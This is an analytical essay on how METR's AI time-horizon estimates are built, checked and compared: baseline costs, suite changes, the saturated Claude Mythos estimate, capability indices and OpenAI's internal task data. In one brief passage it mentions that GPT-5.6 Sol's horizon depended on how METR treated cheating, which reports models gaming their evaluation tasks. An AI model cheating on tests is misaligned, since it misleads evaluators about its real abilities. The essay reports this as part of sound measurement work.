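Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks of 32 hours, each with two successful human baselines. Those baselines take 3,200 hours of expert work. About half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks failed, and if failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the total is 6,400 hours. Lee reported that METR pays at least $50 an hour, but people who can do four days of specialized machine-learning or security work often cost much more. At $160 an hour, the baselines would cost just over a million dollars, excluding the cost of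 building the tasks.

The cost doubles each time the length of the longest task in the suite doubles. The table assumes ten tasks per doubling, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with two successful baselines per task and no failed attempts.

| Task lengths | Expert hours | Weeks of work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 hours | 460 | 12 |
| 32 to 64 hours | 920 | 23 |
| 64 to 128 hours | 1,850 | 46 |
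| 128 to 256 hours | 3,690 | 92 |

Each row keeps the suite ahead of the models for one more doubling, which takes 3.6 months at the current rate. To keep up, an evaluator must double its spending on baselines about that often.

Time is as much of a constraint as money. Ten people working full time would need 16 weeks for the 6,400 hours, and the longest horizon would double again in that time. The evaluator therefore has to start building tasks for models that don't exist yet and guess how long the tasks should be.

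Estimating the lengths takes far less work than measuring them, and baselining a random sample of the tasks shows whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. Getting two baselines each for ten of the 50 tasks would take 640 hours of successful attempts, instead of 3,200 for all 50. With the errors METR found in its own estimates and baselines, the evaluator could then estimate the average bias to within a factor of about two in each direction, with 95% confidence. This check would detect estimates that are four times too long on average but could miss a twofold error. The sample has to be random because people are more likely to finish the easier tasks, whose estimates may be the most accurate.

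### Joining an old suite to a new one

The easiest safeguard is to run old models on the new tasks. Suppose model A has a horizon of 4 hours on the old suite and model B has 8, while on the new suite B has 6 hours and a newer model, C, has 18. B's horizon is twice A's on the old suite, and C's is three times B's on the new one, so the horizon grew sixfold from A to C. Dividing C's new figure by A's old one would understate that growth as 4.5-fold. Economists link price indexes in the same way when they change the basket of goods, comparing prices only within one basket at a time.

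A single linking model isn't enough, because the conversion factor depends on which model is used. Between TH1 and TH1.1, it would have been 1.55 using GPT-5, 1.07 using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.42 using the November 2023 GPT-4. The average over all seven models is 0.96, which makes the suites look equivalent because the differences for weak and strong models nearly cancel. The evaluator should use several models near the level where the new series takes over, but none so strong that it saturates the old suite.

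Developers withdraw old models. METR left some out of TH1.1 for this reason, and it ran two others, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on the new tasks in its old test system while they were still available. An evaluator can prepare by running models on unreleased candidate tasks before the models are withdrawn. Open-weight models make good permanent reference points because anyone can download and keep them. METR has measured several, including models from DeepSeek and Qwen, though for its private tasks it must find a company that runs the model reliably and keeps no data.

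Running agents costs much less than timing people. Six runs on each of TH1.1's 73 added tasks come to 438 runs per model, less than half of a normal evaluation. When only a task's human time changes, the evaluator can refit the curve to the old results without new runs.

The two suites should also share a core of unchanged tasks, spread over all lengths and subjects. If a model's success rate on the core changes between versions, the cause must be the test system, the scaffold or luck. If it changes only on the rest of the suite, the new tasks are the cause. The core needs renewing, since the strongest models will eventually solve all of it and its older tasks are more likely to leak into training data. Replacing part of it at each revision keeps a large overlap between consecutive versions. Faulty tasks don't belong in the core, even if removing them makes the overlap smaller.

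Publishing both series lets readers see how much the change of suite affects the estimates. METR keeps the TH1 and TH1.1 estimates on its results page and has released the data for both, but its TH1 series stops with models from November 2025. Continuing the old series for a few more models would have given more points of comparison, at least for models the old suite could still measure. Evaluators should also state, with each doubling time they publish, which suite they used and the release date of the first model included.

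Finally, the evaluator should publish its selection rule along with the new tasks. TH1.1 gained the HCAST tasks that had passed quality checks by then. This is a reasonable way to get more good tasks, but it does not keep their difficulty constant. It also helps to publish the horizons after each change, first with the faulty tasks removed or repaired, then with the human times corrected, and last with the new tasks added. METR measured the effect of its new test system separately. If it had done the same for the three kinds of task changes, readers could tell how much of GPT-5's 55% increase was a correction and how much came from a different mix of tasks.

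## Reporting the estimate and comparing it with other evidence

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with an estimated 50% time horizon of roughly 16 hours. The same day, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

Sixteen hours is a sensible limit because TH1.1 has only five tasks that long or longer. If the tasks are unrelated, a model with a true success rate of 50% on them would solve all five about 3% of the time and at least four 19% of the time. A perfect score is therefore just enough to conclude that a model's success rate is above 50%, and so that its horizon is longer than 16 hours, but a single failure leaves the question open. Even a perfect score can't show how much longer the horizon is.

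### How people read the Mythos estimate

Many people read the estimate as a sign that AI was taking off. The newsletter Faster, Please! (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*) described a weekend of excitement on X and reported that Mythos had completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours. A horizon describes average success rather than the longest task a model has completed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, because METR could no longer measure the limits of what models can do.

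The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that 50% success is a low bar and that the graph covers only software tasks. He called Wildeford's worry a red herring because the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% success and even more at 95%.

Marcus was right about 80%. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and TH1.1 has at least 31 tasks longer than that. But a stricter success rate doesn't help with Wildeford's problem that the suite had too few hard tasks to show where the model usually fails. At 95%, the suite has tasks longer than the horizon, but METR can hardly measure the horizon because showing more than 95% success at some length takes about 59 unrelated tasks without a failure, and TH1.1 has about 15 per doubling of task length above one minute.

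Marcus also pointed out that nobody knows whether time horizons at 95% or 99% success will keep rising. METR expects them to, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This similarity is modest support, since METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curves.

How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. If a person can check a one-hour task in ten minutes and redoes it when the agent fails, the task takes 40 minutes of human time on average instead of 60. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

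### A point, a range, a lower bound or no figure

An evaluator with a result like this can publish a single number, but the Mythos figures show how much it would depend on the slope. Horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80% imply a slope of 1, while Opus 4.6's slope was about 0.6. With that lower slope and the same 80% horizon, Mythos would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

A range is better, but its upper end may be meaningless. The Decoder reported that the interval for METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than 20 hours, and that METR said the upper limit was probably noise from limited data. If an evaluator doesn't believe one end of an interval, it seems more honest to leave that end open.

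Evaluators can publish a lower bound even when a suite is nearly saturated, and they don't need to fit a curve to get one. If a model solves at least 21 of TH1.1's 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it would solve over half of such tasks. Solving 20 falls just short. If the tasks are related, the model must solve more of them to support the same claim, which also depends on the recorded task lengths being accurate.

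If the evaluator reports three successive models as "at least 16 hours" and plots each at 16, the chart makes progress seem to stop. The evaluator should mark these values as lower bounds, for example with upward arrows, and either leave them out of the trend line or fit the line with a method that allows for bounds.

The last option is to publish no figure. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once a model is public and it can stand behind the number. In early September 2026, its results page still had the 16-hour notice, and Mythos Preview was the last model METR had added. The page had no horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR attributes such gaps partly to limited capacity and warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

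Withholding figures can also distort the trend. If the missing models are the ones too capable for the suite to measure, the chart makes growth look slower than it is. Readers would learn more from a note such as "tested, too few failures for an estimate" than from a gap.

METR has since moved to harder tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on them. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were awkward for readers who wanted one number, but they showed how much the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating.

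### Predicting horizons from broader indices

When a suite can't measure a model, some analysts predict its horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam describes a rule of thumb in which about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon:

predicted horizon = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

Here E is the new model's index score, and h₀ and E₀ are the horizon and score of a model that METR has measured. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the rule predicts that GPT-5's horizon is four doublings longer, or 16 times as long.

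When long tasks are scarce, an index has the advantage of combining results from many benchmarks, so a few lucky successes affect it less. Marcus cited a chart by Naam in which Mythos was not far off the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) trend, which is some evidence against a sudden leap in general ability.

An index has no unit of time, so the hours in the prediction come entirely from METR's horizons. An error shared by all of METR's task lengths therefore carries over to every predicted horizon. Errors that affect only the long tasks change the number of index points per doubling of the horizon. For a model 20 points above the last one METR could measure well, the rule predicts a 16-fold longer horizon with five points per doubling and a tenfold longer one with six. More benchmark results would make E more precise but would not correct either kind of error.

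Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal index in this way. According to Naam, he estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is fairly close to METR's 27 hours, but the agreement doesn't confirm METR's task lengths, because his estimate depends on them.

Indices and horizons can also be wrong in the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: ECI, METR's 50% horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the first three measures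 concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in that measure.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR also cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Converting the index into hours would carry any exaggeration over to the predicted horizons.

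A model's index score can be a poor guide to how well it does real work. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of ECI, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on the real tasks.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

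OpenAI has published the most detailed data on real work. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents independently completed the tasks its researchers gave them. We can roughly convert these figures into horizons by placing each group of tasks at its logarithmic midpoint and drawing a logistic curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
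|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours. The October figure happens to match Naam's own estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI, which he adjusted for unclear or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. His estimate for Google, from similar data, is nine minutes.

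Naam argues from these data that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Horizons predicted from ECI are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. He accepts that the charts may be correct about the benchmark itself, but he objects to people using them to judge how well AI can do real work, especially AI research. He thinks the gap is growing.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of success rate. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours and 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. The gap at 80% is larger partly because real requests include some that no agent could satisfy. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible at any length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the others. With a slope of 1, the impossible requests cut the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam's adjustment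 is meant to remove this effect, and he says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

Differences in human times probably explain more of the gap. METR's task lengths are for a skilled person who is new to the project. If OpenAI's are closer to the time its own researchers need, the same work counts as a much shorter task. Naam mentions an estimated difference of up to tenfold, and METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Dividing the 12-fold gap at 50% by 5 leaves 2.4, and dividing it by 18 leaves less than 1, so human times alone could account for that whole gap. The 33-fold gap at 80% would shrink to about twofold to sevenfold. METR's factors come from a few issues in one repository, so they show only that the explanation is plausible.

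The mix of OpenAI's tasks also changes. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of the work and the rest was serving code, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. The mix could also have become harder, because people tend to delegate more ambitious work as agents improve.

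METR and OpenAI also score tasks differently. METR mostly uses programs to check results. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in OpenAI's series, published in September, states that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and that human times were estimates. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of the tasks had been uncertain and 46% of the rest had succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

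Human help also complicates the comparison, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person, so its horizons don't measure how well an agent works with occasional guidance. But counting only unaided successes may exclude tasks that the agent would have finished without help.

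Even so, a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over 27-hour jobs. METR rejects that reading because its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. In its follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. OpenAI's data are good evidence of how large the difference can be.

Naam's claim about growth is harder to answer, because a constant difference in human times can't make growth slower. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, whereas METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give 3.8-fold growth. So the gap at 50% widened, but only by about half. The implied 80% horizon grew by 30%, which fits Naam's claim of slow progress much better. Neither figure settles the question, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during those months and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the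 slope.

Even a constant gap as large as a factor of 33 would delay forecasts by only about a year and a half, the time that about five doublings take at METR's rate. If growth on real work is also slower, the delay is longer and keeps increasing.

### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's November update also included work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers graded. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

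Such grades show the direction of progress but are hard to turn into a horizon, because the result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as success. Suppose graders use a ten-point scale, and an agent's scores average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the agent passes 37% of the time when the passing score is 6 and 16% of the time when it is 7. At a slope of 0.6, the higher passing score makes the horizon more than six times shorter. Human time is also a poor measure for this work, because a researcher can design an evaluation in an afternoon or spend months improving it.

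It is therefore better to publish these results as grades next to the horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

### Horizons in other fields

In an earlier study, from July 2025, METR looked for the same growth in other fields, using nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some information about how long the tasks take humans. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

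This supports the idea that rapid growth isn't specific to METR's suite, but the individual horizon estimates are rough. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.87 in natural logarithms. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes 30 minutes and a model scores 80%. Its horizon is almost two and a half hours with the assumed slope, but one hour with a slope of 2. METR found this error on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper and using the assumed one greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

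Many human times were rough too. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher built a simple app and timed himself on the questions. For the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, METR used the lengths of demonstrations. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a short horizon on it may reflect trouble with clicking more than trouble with long tasks.

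In some fields a time horizon makes no sense, and a plain percentage is more informative. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes of video, but questions about a longer video don't necessarily take more work to answer. METR excluded a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

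The study also has the same weakness as METR's suite, because nearly all its evidence comes from benchmarks that are cheap to run and score. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly do not test.

### Reading one published horizon

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good model to practice on because METR has published more checks of its time horizon than it has for most other models. A reader who sees "about 12 hours" on the chart can look up the following.

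| What to look up | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Task suite | TH1.1, 228 tasks |
| 95% interval | 5 to 66 hours |
| Tasks near the estimate | 26 tasks of 8 to 16 hours |
| Tasks well above it | 5 tasks of 16 hours or more, none over 30 |
| Measured human times | 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |
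| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours |

The upper end of the interval Lee reported is more than twice the length of the longest task, so a reader should ignore it. The lower end has better support, but it comes from the full suite, including the public research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. If the interval for private tasks is proportionally as wide, its lower end is about 3 hours. The three alternative estimates in the table are all below 12 hours. They aren't independent, but together they make a horizon under 12 hours more likely than not. Allowing for failed human attempts would raise these estimates somewhat.

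On METR's software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of probably 5 to 12 hours and almost certainly more than 3, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled newcomer. That is clearly longer than the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interval on TH1 ended at 94 minutes. The estimate doesn't establish that the horizon doubled after Opus 4.5, which had an estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes on the same suite. An employer also can't infer from it how often Opus 4.6 would finish a day's work in the company's own code. To find out, the employer would have to give it a sample of past jobs, with times from people who know the code, and have those people judge the results.
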